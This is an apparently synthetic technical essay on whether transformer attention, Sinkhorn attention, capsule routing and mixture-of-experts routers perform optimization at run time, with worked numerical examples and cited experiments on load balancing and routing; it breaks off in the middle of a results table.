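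Several groups have since asked how a transformer would have to change for the energy reading to hold. Transformer layers add the output of attention to the vector that each token already has. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, showed that this addition is exactly one gradient step on an energy if each head uses one matrix for both keys and values, and a second matrix for both queries and mapping the head's result back to the token's vector. They trained language models on the scale of a hundred million parameters with these restrictions, and the models could match standard ones. They also remark that a single step rarely reaches a well-optimized state, and they tested layers that repeat the step.

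In *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result using an energy function from thermodynamics, and extended it to linear attention, which omits the softmax. Their theorem requires fixed-length vectors as well as tied matrices, and they note that the value matrices of real models are less constrained. They also replaced the plain gradient step with faster methods, such as momentum and an approximation to Newton's method, and their experiments give this approach preliminary support.

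The clearest case of real energy descent is the network in *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for it. The paper defines an energy function for a whole set of tokens and derives the layer from it. The network applies a single block repeatedly, and the energy falls as it runs. In one demonstration, described in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), the block restores an image when half of its patches are hidden.

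In the Energy Transformer, each token serves as a key for other tokens as well as a query, so moving it changes their energies too. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), the model therefore adds a term to the usual attention update to guarantee that the energy falls, and it has no separate value matrix. It was competitive on image completion and two graph tasks, so energy descent at run time is workable. However, the designers had to add a term to obtain this descent, which counts against the view that standard attention already performs it.

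### Solving a problem without searching

The theorem about the weights holds without these restrictions, but it doesn't settle whether a head is optimizing just because it outputs the solution to an optimization problem.

The table above compared options for the river example, including equal weights and all the weight on "river". The layer makes no such comparison and only evaluates the softmax formula. Similarly, the lowest point of the parabola x² − 6x + 10 is at x = 3, which school algebra finds as 6/2. A calculator that divides 6 by 2 returns the answer to a minimization problem without trying any value of x.

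Whether a closed-form solution such as softmax counts as optimization depends partly on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search through possible outputs, which a softmax does not perform. Millidge's formula for direct optimization requires only that the output minimize some objective for the current input, and a softmax does this exactly, with −J as the objective. But his description of direct optimizers includes iteration and search, so a softmax does not fit it. Engineers do say that they optimize when they fit a line by solving an equation.

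A drawback of the wide definition is that it applies to every softmax. Martins and Astudillo list other uses of the function, including logistic regression and the last layer of image classifiers. If a classifier gives "dog", "fox" and "cat" the scores 2, 1 and 0, its output probabilities maximize J just as the attention weights did, with the same value of 2.408. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, chose image classifiers as an example of systems that do not optimize.

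Even a single gate solves an optimization problem. As Martins and Astudillo note, the softmax of the scores z and 0 gives the first option a weight of σ(z). An LSTM's forget gate therefore solves a small entropy-regularized maximization problem when it turns 3 into 0.95. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, solves a minimization problem, because its output is the non-negative number closest to its input. By this definition, nearly every part of a network optimizes, so the term no longer distinguishes networks that search from those that don't.

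The scores come from the trained matrices W_Q and W_K, and J rewards a high average score whether or not the scores help predict the next token. The value vectors, which are what the head passes on, don't appear in J. If an experimenter replaced them with random vectors, the attention weights in that layer would stay the same and would still be optimal by J.

Litman's analysis of training makes the gap between J and the task loss precise. Let uⱼ be the rate at which the task loss would fall if key j received more weight. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the score of that key is

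∂L/∂sⱼ = −(pⱼ/τ)(uⱼ − ū)

where ū is the average of all the u's, weighted by the current attention. Gradient descent raises the score of a key whose contribution is better than this average and lowers the others.

Suppose that, in the river example, only more weight on "bank" would help, so that u is 0 for "river", 1 for "bank" and 0 for "the". The average ū is then 0.245. A training step pushes the score of "bank" up in proportion to 0.185 and those of "river" and "the" down in proportion to 0.163 and 0.022. In the forward pass, "river" still gets 0.665 of the attention, because the layer has no access to u, which depends on the correct next token. The weights are optimal under J even though more weight on "bank" would lower the loss, and only training can correct them.

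### What a defender can still claim

The theorem shows that attention is more than a learned approximation. The straight line that approximated the square root was off by 70 when the input was 100, whereas softmax returns the weights that exactly maximize J for scores of any size, including scores that never occurred in training. The learned matrices that produce the scores can still fail on an unfamiliar input.

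A defender can therefore describe an attention head as a learned scorer followed by an exact solver for a small, fixed problem. The solver can handle only some changes to that problem. Litman shows that if J includes a penalty for attending to distant tokens, the solution is a softmax of scores lowered in proportion to distance, as in the existing method ALiBi. A designer who changes the temperature or the penalty gets the new optimum without retraining, though not necessarily a better prediction. But if the designer replaces the entropy term with the one in sparsemax, the layer needs a different formula to compute the solution.

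A stronger claim would be that training has made the scores good estimates of how much each token would help. If so, maximizing the scores would nearly maximize usefulness. Litman's gradient formula gives some reason to expect this, since training raises the scores of keys that help more than average. How accurate the estimates are on new text has to be measured, because it can't be derived from identities about the softmax.

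### Sinkhorn attention

Some mechanisms have no closed-form solution and must iterate for each input. In ordinary attention, each query distributes one unit of attention across the keys, but a popular key may receive many units and an unpopular one almost nothing. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) also requires each key to receive exactly one unit in total. This turns the one-sided transport problem into a two-sided one and links all the queries, because the more attention one query gives a key, the less the others can give it.

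Sinkhorn's 1964 algorithm solves the problem iteratively. It starts from the matrix of exponentiated scores, with one row per query and one column per key. It divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats until all the row and column sums are close to one. If two queries have the exponentiated scores (8, 2) and (4, 4), dividing by the row sums gives (0.80, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.50). The first key then receives a total weight of 1.3 and the second 0.7. Over the next four divisions, the first query's weight on the first key goes from 0.80 to 0.62, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.67, and it converges to two-thirds.

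The first division is the softmax, so ordinary attention is Sinkhorn attention stopped after one step. Sander and colleagues found three to five steps sufficient in practice. Their networks outperformed standard transformers at three-dimensional shape classification, sentiment analysis and German-to-English translation, but these results don't show that the extra optimization caused the gains. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, describe the effect as similar to raising the entropy of the attention weights, so that tokens attend to one another more evenly. They also found that Sinkhorn attention delays a known problem in deep attention networks, where the vectors of all tokens become alike.

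Sander and colleagues studied a very deep stack of attention layers that share the same symmetric weights and have no feed-forward blocks. They proved that with Sinkhorn normalization, but not with softmax, the movement of all the tokens through the layers follows the gradient of a single energy, measured by the distance that transport theory uses between distributions. This fits with the results of Xu and Ren, who let one token move while the others stay fixed, because a step that lowers one token's energy need not lower a common energy when every token moves at once.

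The strict two-sided condition cannot work in a model that generates text from left to right. No earlier token can attend to the last one, so the last token must give its whole unit of attention to itself. The next-to-last token must then do the same, and so on back to the first, so no token attends to any other. The method suits images and other inputs that a network processes all at once. Some MoE designs use a similar balancing step to assign tokens to experts.

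Sinkhorn's algorithm works toward a solution at run time, and more steps bring it closer. However, its scores still come from trained matrices, and it does not use the value vectors. Each step corrects the row or column sums, which is more like a thermostat correcting the temperature than like comparing candidate plans.

### Routing by agreement in capsule networks

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built a router that takes into account what its options do with the input. A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is a vector. The length of the vector represents the probability that some object or part is present in an image, and its direction represents properties such as position and slant. Each lower capsule i multiplies its output by a trained matrix to predict the output of each higher capsule j. Call this prediction uᵢⱼ. The network then has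 to settle how strongly to couple each part to each possible whole. It does so in a loop:

1. Set a routing score bᵢⱼ to 0 for every pair.
2. For each lower capsule, take the softmax of its scores over all the higher capsules. This gives the couplings cᵢⱼ.
3. For each higher capsule, add up the predictions, weighted by the couplings: sⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ.
4. Shrink sⱼ to a vector vⱼ that points the same way and has length |sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²), which is always below 1.
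5. Add the agreement, the dot product of uᵢⱼ and vⱼ, to bᵢⱼ. Go back to step 2.

As a toy example, suppose two lower capsules have found two strokes of a handwritten digit. Both predict (1, 0) for the "7" capsule, but for the "4" capsule one predicts (1, 0) and the other predicts (−1, 0).

| Round | Coupling of each stroke to "7" | Output length of "7" | Output length of "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
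| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |

In round 1, the strokes split evenly between the digits. The two predictions for "4" cancel out, while those for "7" reinforce each other, so the agreement is 0.5 with "7" and 0 with "4". The next softmax moves the couplings towards "7", which lengthens its output and raises the agreement again.

Unlike the experts in an MoE layer, the higher capsules produce outputs for the current image before the routing is settled, and the couplings depend on those outputs. If the prediction matrices for "7" were random, the strokes would probably stop agreeing, and the couplings would change. The loop thus evaluates the higher capsules on the current input and shifts weight to those that do better. The drawback is that every higher capsule has to run in every round, so an MoE layer that worked this way could not save computation by skipping experts.

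A loop that updates scores need not minimize anything in particular. According to Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, Hinton and his co-workers did not believe that their routing loop minimized any sensible objective. Ye and colleagues propose one. They prove that each round raises, or at least does not lower, the sum over higher capsules of

|sⱼ| − arctan |sⱼ|

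subject to the condition that each lower capsule's couplings are non-negative and add up to one. In the toy example, the sum rises from 0.21 to 0.35 and then to 0.52. It would reach 0.89 if both strokes coupled entirely to "7". The objective favours long combined predictions, which is what agreeing parts produce.

Sabour and colleagues found that more rounds of routing helped on a hard task, recognizing pairs of handwritten digits that overlapped by about 80%. The error rate was 7.5% with one round and 5.2% with three, against 8.1% for a conventional network. On single digits, going from one round to three reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25% when the network also learned to reconstruct the image, but didn't help otherwise. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of extra computation at run time, because the number of rounds also differed in training. Sabour and colleagues recommended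 three rounds because additional rounds tended to make the network overfit its training images.

The routing objective still differs from the task loss. When Ye and colleagues ran the routing loop on random predictions for more than five rounds, the outputs of some higher capsules fell to zero and others grew close to full length. They attribute this to the shape of the objective, which rewards extreme couplings. They also report that in most cases, different routing algorithms changed the strength of the links but not the classification.

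## What the training losses on a gate optimize

A capsule network can compare its options at run time because measuring the agreement between predictions doesn't require the right answer. Most gates learn from losses that do require it, or from penalties on how thousands of tokens spread over the experts, and neither signal is available when a gate processes a new token. Even the original mixture of experts, which runs all its experts on every input, has no way to check at run time which one is right.

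### Responsibilities in the classical mixture

Jacobs and colleagues introduced the mixture of experts in 1991, and Jordan and Jacobs extended it in 1994. Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Talk*, restate the design for language models. Each expert e is a complete model that gives the next token a probability ℓₑ, and the gate gives that expert a weight gₑ. The loss for one token is

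L = −log Σ gₑ ℓₑ

Suppose that the gate gives two experts the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and that the token which came next had a probability of 0.1 under expert 1 and 0.8 under expert 2. The mixture gave it 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38, for a loss of 0.97. Each expert's share of the 0.38 is its responsibility:

rₑ = gₑ ℓₑ / Σ gⱼ ℓⱼ

The responsibilities are 0.16 and 0.84. By Bayes' rule, they are what the weights should have been, given the right token.

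If the gate is a softmax over scores, the gradient of the loss with respect to expert e's score is gₑ − rₑ, here 0.44 for expert 1 and −0.44 for expert 2. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights towards the responsibilities, and a step of size 1 on the scores would change the weights to 0.38 and 0.62. The responsibilities also set each expert's share of the training signal. The gradient with respect to log ℓₑ is −rₑ, so expert 2 receives 84% of the signal from this token. According to Filippova and colleagues, training typically alternates between improving the experts and improving the router, a scheme known as EM.

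At run time, the gate returns the weights it has learned for such inputs, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and both experts compute a probability for every possible next token. But the actual next token isn't known yet, so we can't tell which of those probabilities is the ℓ in the formula. The mixture can only average the two predictions using the gate's weights. After training on many tokens, those weights may be good forecasts of the responsibilities, which makes the gate an amortized optimizer in Millidge's sense.

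In text, part of the answer is known, because the user has already written the beginning. SmallTalk LM, a mixture of language models built by Filippova and colleagues, uses this beginning to choose an expert. Each expert is paired with a very small language model of 4.4 million parameters. At run time, every small model computes the probability of the first 256 tokens, and the expert whose small model assigns them the highest probability processes the whole text. If all experts have equal prior probability, Bayes' rule makes this the expert with the highest responsibility for the opening.

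SmallTalk LM evaluates an objective on the current input and uses it to compare alternatives. The evaluation is indirect because the small models score the opening of the text in place of the experts, which have between 335 million and 1.3 billion parameters each. Filippova and colleagues note that the experts could score the opening themselves, but all of them would then have to run, which would cancel most of the computational savings. The objective is also a proxy, because the router measures only how well a model predicts the opening, which probably indicates how well it will predict the rest.

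With 1.3-billion-parameter experts, the mixture's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was up to almost 18% lower than that of a single model that required nearly the same computation in training and use. The mixture beat the single model even when the router used only 32 tokens. Much of this gain may come from having up to 32 specialized experts rather than from how the router selects among them, although the method also beat a simpler router that grouped texts by word frequencies.

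### What the prediction loss teaches a sparse router

An MoE layer inside a transformer gives up two things that responsibilities need. Its experts return vectors, not predictions, so an expert has no likelihood of its own. And only k experts run. Yoon and colleagues derived what the prediction loss C can still teach the router. For a fixed route S, with layer output y, the gradient with respect to expert j's score is

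∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − y) if j is in S, and 0 otherwise

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The formula compares each selected expert's output with the weighted average of the selected experts, much as Litman's formula for attention compared each key with the average key.

In the earlier example of "the river bank", experts 1 and 3 ran with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. They returned (4, 0) and (0, 2), so the layer's output was (2.92, 0.54). Suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit added to the output's second entry and doesn't depend on the first, so ∇C is (0, −1). In the second entry, expert 3 returned more than the weighted average of 0.54 and expert 1 returned less. The gradient is therefore 0.39 for expert 1's score and −0.39 for expert 3's, and the update lowers expert 1's score and raises expert 3's by the same amount.

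Expert 2 did not run, so its gradient is zero whatever it would have returned. It might have returned (0, 10), which would have helped far more than either of the other experts' outputs. The classical mixture runs every expert and weights each by its success, so its gradient would have reflected how much expert 2 helped.

With k = 1, the selected expert's output is the layer's output, so the difference in the formula is zero and the router gets no gradient from the prediction loss. A designer can avoid this by applying the softmax to all the experts and not rescaling the selected expert's weight to 1. The idle experts' scores then also receive a gradient, because they appear in the softmax's denominator. This gradient depends on their probabilities and on the selected expert's output, so it still contains no information about what the idle experts would have output.

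An idle expert's score for a token can also change through updates from other tokens, because the router applies the same weights to every token. Expert 2 ran for "bank" in "the savings bank", whose vector was (−1, 2). Suppose an update there raises its score by 0.5. Ignoring the bias, the same update raises its score for the river vector (1, 2) by 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3, because the dot product of the two vectors is 3 and that of the savings vector with itself is 5. Enough such updates could bring expert 2 into the route for the river sentence, and the loss would then start to depend on its output there.

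Yoon and colleagues call the missing information a counterfactual blind spot, and argue that no part of a standard router can infer the losses of untried routes without an extra training signal. That seems slightly too strong, since a linear router does extrapolate from the tokens on which an expert ran. But this extrapolation is only a guess, and it remains untested until the expert enters the top k. They also use the blind spot to explain why, as earlier research observed, routes settle early in training and change little afterwards. The gradient refines the weights within an established pattern but provides no comparison with other patterns. Their tests on frozen models, which found better routes than the chosen ones for many hard tokens, are consistent with this account.

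### The load-balancing loss

Routers trained only on the prediction loss often send most tokens to a few experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes a cycle in which the router sends more tokens to the better-trained experts, which gives them more training and leaves the rest further behind. Imbalance also wastes money, because the processors that hold the rarely used experts sit idle.

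The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. Yoon and colleagues give the version associated with the Switch Transformer, an MoE model from Google:

R = λ N Σ fᵢ p̄ᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of all selections in a batch that went to expert i, p̄ᵢ is the average probability that the router's softmax gave it, N is the number of experts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts receive shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and each expert's average probability equals its share, the loss without λ is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. If every share and probability is 0.25, it is 1.

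The shares are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training treats them as constants and changes only the probabilities. For a token with router probabilities pᵢ in a batch of T tokens, the gradient with respect to expert i's score is

∂R/∂sᵢ = (λN/T) pᵢ (fᵢ − Σ pⱼ fⱼ)

If the token's probabilities are also 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted average load in the brackets is 0.52. The gradient is then 0.504λ/T for expert 1 and −0.168λ/T for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers expert 1's score and raises the other three.

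This formula has the same form as the one for the prediction loss, with load in place of usefulness. It doesn't include any expert's output, so if expert 1 handles one token perfectly and another badly, and the router gave both tokens the same probabilities, the penalty pushes both away from expert 1 equally hard. Yoon and colleagues point out that the balancing losses of other current models have the same property. Balancing can still help the router indirectly, because it makes rarely used experts run more often, and the prediction loss depends only on the outputs of experts that run.

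The two losses conflict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with four strengths of balancing loss, from zero to 0.01. Routing collapsed onto a few experts when the balancing loss was weak or absent, and the models predicted text noticeably worse when it was strong.

Both losses apply only during training. The router still tends to spread tokens across experts afterwards, but that tendency is fitted to the mix of text in its training data. If a service receives only legal documents, the model may send 70% of the tokens to expert 1, and nothing in the router will correct this.

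### Balancing with a bias

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed a method that balances the experts without adding a loss. Each expert gets a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The layer selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but computes the gate weights from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run and not how much each one counts. After every training batch, a simple rule changes the biases:

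bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

An overloaded expert's bias falls by u, and an underloaded expert's bias rises by u. Wang and colleagues found that u = 0.001 worked well for scores between 0 and 1. Backpropagation treats the biases as constants.

Four tokens and two experts are enough to follow the rule. With k = 1, each expert should get two tokens.

| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 | Choice without bias | Choice with biases −0.06 and 0.06 |
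|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

At first, expert 1 gets three of the four tokens. If the same tokens arrive in every batch and u is 0.03, the biases reach −0.06 and 0.06 after two batches. Token C then scores 0.64 for expert 1 and 0.66 for expert 2, so it moves to expert 2. The loads are now equal, and the biases stop changing. With u = 0.001, the move would take 51 batches.

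C was the right token to move, because it loses only 0.1 by the router's scores. The sum of the scores falls from 3.0 to 2.9, and no other even split reaches 2.9. Han and Zhong show that this is no accident. They write balanced routing as an assignment problem: choose xᵢₖ, which is 1 if token i goes to expert k and 0 otherwise, so as to

maximize Σ γᵢₖ xᵢₖ

where γᵢₖ is the router's score, every token gets exactly K experts and every expert gets exactly L tokens. It is a two-sided problem like the one behind Sinkhorn attention, but without the entropy term. A standard way to handle a constraint is to attach a price to it. With a price pₖ on each expert's places, the objective becomes

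Σ (γᵢₖ + pₖ) xᵢₖ − L Σ pₖ

For fixed dual variables pₖ, the best assignment sends each token i to the K experts with the highest γᵢₖ + pₖ. For a fixed assignment, pₖ should decrease if expert k is overloaded and increase if it is underloaded. A primal-dual method alternates between these two steps. DeepSeek's procedure is a primal-dual method in which the top-k selection is the primal step, the bias update is the dual step, and the biases are the dual variables, so a crowded expert has a negative bias.

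Han and Zhong then analyze the idealized case in which the scores stay the same from batch to batch. They prove that tokens move only to experts with a lighter load and that, if the steps are small enough, every expert's load ends up within E − 1 tokens of the target, where E is the number of experts. In their experiments, with 64 experts, 6 active per token and about 262,000 tokens per batch, the target is about 24,600 tokens and the margin would be 63. Real training changes the scores constantly, so they also treat the scores as random draws. They prove that, for some choices of step size, the accumulated shortfall against the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with the number of batches.

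This is optimization in a full sense, with an objective, constraints and steps towards a solution. But it runs from one batch to the next during training, and the biases are constant within each forward pass. The objective also contains only the router's own scores, so even a perfect solution would be the best assignment according to γ, which may differ from the one that predicts the text best.

To make the bias reflect quality, *PADD* (2026), a method for training an MoE model from an ordinary one, adds a term that raises the bias of experts whose tokens earned more than the average reward. The reward comes only from tokens that the expert processed, so untried routes still contribute nothing. The bias is also a single number per expert, so it cannot record that an expert is good at some tokens and bad at others.

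Wang and colleagues reported that using biases instead of a balancing loss improved both prediction and load balance. Perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with one billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with three billion. The busiest expert's excess over the average load fell from 72% to 4% in the smaller model and from 52% to 4% in the larger one. They attribute the better predictions to the absence of the balancing loss's gradient, which interferes with the gradient of the prediction loss.

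A later experiment by DeepSeek suggests a different explanation. The loss in Wang's comparison penalized imbalance within each sequence, whereas the biases balance whole batches, which lets a sequence about law use mostly "legal" experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares both methods with a loss that penalizes imbalance only across the batch. At one billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with the sequence-wise loss and 2.253 with either the biases or the batch-wise loss. At three billion, the figures were 2.085 and 2.080. So a balancing loss did as well as the biases when it let individual sequences use the experts unevenly.

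Han and Zhong found a trade-off between balance and validation loss, where Wang and colleagues had found an improvement in both. In a search over 216 small models, Han and Zhong's best model with a balancing loss had the lowest imbalance of the four methods they compared but the highest validation loss, 3.690 against 3.654 for DeepSeek's rule. Which method balances better evidently depends on how strong the balancing loss is.

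### The biases after training

According to the DeepSeek-V3 report, the step u for the 671-billion-parameter model was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and zero for the last 500 billion, about 3% of the total. The biases therefore stopped changing before the main phase of training ended, while gradient descent kept adjusting the other parameters. Wang and colleagues' algorithm returns the biases with the weights as part of the finished model. When DeepSeek-V3 serves users, the company handles overload differently, by running extra copies of busy experts.

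According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), routing can become unstable late in the training of large models. Beam's developers suspected that constant bias steps do harm once the routes have mostly settled, so they too reduced the step size, lowering it gradually from 0.001 to zero after a warm-up period. They report that this made routing much more stable.

A frozen bias continues to affect routing after the competition that produced it has ended. In the example above, training lowered expert 1's bias relative to expert 2's because three of the four tokens competed for expert 1's places. Suppose that training stops there and a user later sends token C alone. Expert 1 has no other work, and its original score for C is higher, 0.7 against 0.6. The layer still picks expert 2, because with the biases added, expert 2 scores 0.66 and expert 1 scores 0.64.

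*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) provides evidence that this harms trained models. The experimenters took four models that had been further trained with bias-based balancing and set all the biases to zero, changing nothing else. The load became less even, but the models predicted held-out text better. On text from a single domain, the biases had removed about half of the information that the routes carried about the input, and setting them to zero restored more than half of what was lost. Balancing does this harm because it spreads a stream of text from one domain over all the experts, including those poorly suited to it.

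The paper concludes that the experts still work better with the router's own selection than with the biased one. It doesn't recommend removing the biases in practice, since the load would be less balanced across experts and nobody has tested the effect at a larger scale or on downstream tasks. The effect could also be smaller in a model whose training text has a similar mix to its users' text.

Software outside the model can keep adjusting penalties after training. *RankCast* (2026), a system for serving MoE models, optimizes hardware load by raising the penalty on overloaded processors every eight forward passes while processing users' prompts.

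### Balancing in recent open models

DeepSeek used the bias method again for its 2026 models, which have up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report gives the same step of 0.001 but mentions no final phase with a step of zero. Like DeepSeek-V3, V4 has a weak balancing loss within each sequence, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, corrects the common claim that V3 has no balancing loss.

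Beam combines the same two methods, with a sequence-wise loss five times as strong, because its developers wanted the experts to stay balanced on data unlike the main training text. They added a third term, the router z-loss, to keep the router's scores from growing so large that they saturate. Balancing losses also remain common in research. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses them for all the models it compares and describes this as standard practice.

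In V4's first three MoE layers, a fixed hash function replaces the learned router and chooses experts from the token's ID number. "Bank" therefore goes to the same experts in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". These layers need neither scores nor responsibilities, and their routing involves no optimization at run time.

Another of V4's techniques addresses sudden jumps in the loss during training. DeepSeek noticed that these jumps came with extreme values in the MoE layers, and that routing seemed to make those values worse. When a jump occurs, training goes back a little and then, for a while, computes routes with an older copy of the network's weights and everything else with the current weights. DeepSeek reports that this stabilized training without harming performance, but says it does not fully understand why. The finished model computes its routes with its final weights.

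V4 runs a small iterative solver in each forward pass, but not to choose experts. The model keeps several parallel copies of each token's vector and mixes them with a matrix that depends on the input. It applies twenty rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm to make each row and column of the matrix sum to one, which keeps the signals from growing out of control in a deep network.

### When tokens compete for places

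The bias method takes one small step towards a balanced assignment per batch. BASE layers, which Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2021, try to solve the whole assignment problem for each batch. Han and Zhong describe them as using an auction algorithm that stops before reaching an exact solution. In an auction, the price of a crowded expert rises until enough tokens do better with other experts. For the four tokens above, the price of expert 1 would rise until the difference in price exceeded 0.1, and C would move. The biases learned over many batches and the prices found by auction thus lead to the same split, but the auction needs many rounds in every MoE layer, which Han and Zhong consider too slow for large-scale training.

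An auction compares tokens with one another, which no ordinary router does. It moves C because moving A or B would lower the total score more. When a model generates text, however, it processes a user's tokens one by one, so it cannot compare them with later tokens that do not exist yet. The obvious substitute is to send each token to the expert with the highest score. SmallTalk LM does this with whole texts at run time, but in training it also balances the experts. It sorts a large set of sequences by how well the best router model predicts them and fills the experts in that order, so that each gets an equal share.

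Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, selects tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. Each expert gets the same fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it, so the load is always even. A token may go to several experts or to none. In the example, expert 1 gets A and B, and expert 2 gets C and D.

Suppose the tokens are in the order A, B, C, D, and C is replaced by another word that scores 0.85 for expert 1 and still 0.6 for expert 2. Expert 1 now takes A and the new word. B gets no expert, because two other tokens still score higher for expert 2. The model uses B's vector to predict the next word, but whether B gets an expert depends on that word, so in training the answer can leak into the prediction.

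Wang and colleagues estimated how much could leak. If each token uses K of N experts on average and R = K/N, the assignment in one layer can carry more than

K log₂((1 − R)/R)

bits per token. With 16 experts, 2 per token and 9 such layers, this gives about 50 bits. Picking out one token from their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15. The formula gives the capacity of the channel and doesn't show that a network uses it, so they also trained a model with two billion parameters. When the experts chose from groups of 512 tokens, the training loss dropped abnormally, by about 10%, compared with larger groups. Shuffling the tokens across groups before the selection removed most of the drop, which is what one would expect if the model had been reading ahead.

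Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the drop appeared only with small groups. Still, a loss lowered in this way is no use for generating text, because the later tokens do not exist yet. The biases in their own method avoid the problem because they depend only on the load of earlier batches. Using the load of the current sequence could again have let later tokens influence earlier routes.

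Tokens can still compete for places at run time when the whole input is available at once, as with an image or a finished document. A service could also let tokens from different users compete, but each user's answer would then depend on what other users were asking at the same moment. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* describes selection by token, without such competition, as the dominant setting in MoE research.

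### The ponder cost

Training can also penalize the amount of computation. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves published in 2016, a recurrent network may repeat its update several times for one input. After each update, a small gate computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the network's current state. The network stops when the sum of these values reaches a threshold just below 1. If the threshold is 0.99 and the values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, it stops after three updates. It then averages the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, where the last weight is the remainder that brings the total to 1.

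The ponder cost is the number of updates plus the remainder, here 3.3. Training multiplies this cost by a constant τ and adds it to the prediction loss. The number of updates is a whole number and has no gradient, but the remainder shrinks when the earlier halting values grow, so minimizing the cost trains the gate to stop sooner. Minimizing the prediction loss trains the gate to continue where further updates improve the average.

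The finished network computes halting values and adds them up, but it does not compute the ponder cost. The gate receives a kind of feedback, since the state it reads reflects the updates so far, and in this respect it resembles a thermostat more than an MoE router does. But it doesn't estimate how much one more update would reduce the loss and compare that with τ. Changing τ after training has no effect, because τ appears only in the loss. Lowering the halting threshold to 0.6 would make the network in the example stop after two updates, whether or not the third would have reduced the loss by more than τ.

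## Experiments that replace the learned router

A router and its experts are trained together, so a good MoE model's performance may come from either. Several groups have tried to separate their contributions by training the same network again with a router that cannot learn, or that chooses experts at random, and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. If the learned router helps by matching each token with the best expert, replacing it should make the predictions much worse.

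### Routing by a fixed table

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the router with a lookup table. The table assigned every token in the vocabulary to one of 64 experts and was fixed before training. The hash layers in DeepSeek-V4 work the same way. Roller and colleagues trained their networks, which had a single MoE layer with k = 1, to continue Reddit discussions. The results below are validation perplexities, measured on text kept out of training. Lower is better.

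| How the layer picks an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (a dense network with similar computation per token) | 24.90 |
| Learned router with a load-balancing loss | 23.65 |
| Random table, by current token | 23.22 |
| Balanced table, by current token | 23.16 |
| Table that keeps similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Table by previous token | 24.16 |
| Table by position in the text | 25.07 |
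| Table by the next token, which the network has to predict | 1.97 |

A fixed routing table that assigned experts at random did better than the learned router, but one that assigned them by position did no better than a model without experts.

The last row uses the real next token to choose the expert, which makes the comparison unfair because the choice reveals part of the answer. Wang and colleagues measured a similar leak in expert-choice routing. When Roller and colleagues replaced the real next token with a trained network's guess, perplexity rose back to 25.02. A route can help greatly if it carries information that the network lacks, but a router can use only what the network has already computed.

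Roller and colleagues attributed the learned router's result partly to the router changing which tokens an expert receives while the expert is still learning to handle them. At 4.5 billion parameters, a hash layer outperformed a BASE layer throughout training. The BASE model became slightly unstable late in the run, presumably because its assignments were still shifting. They also suspected that learned routers group similar tokens, which might be better separated because they need fine distinctions. When they spread similar tokens over different experts, perplexity fell from 23.90 to 23.17.

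The learned router did better than the tables in some settings. With five MoE layers of 16 experts each, its perplexity was 23.00, against 23.21 for the tables. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 words, its perplexity was 31.76, against 32.32. Roller and colleagues concluded that perhaps none of the existing methods routed particularly well.

### Frozen and redrawn routers

A table that assigns experts by token ignores context, whereas an ordinary router's input is a vector that attention has already modified. In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) compared a normal learned router with two versions of the same router that could not learn. One kept its initial random weights, and the other was given new random weights at every training step. They trained on about 6 billion tokens, using a network the size of the smallest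 GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with four experts in every layer, two of them active.

They also tried both token-level routing, which is the usual kind, and sequence-level routing, which sends all the tokens of a sequence to the same experts. They again measured validation perplexity.

| Router | OpenWebText, by sequence | OpenWebText, by token | Wikipedia, by sequence | Wikipedia, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
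| Learned | 24.98 | 22.63 | 10.67 | 9.91 |
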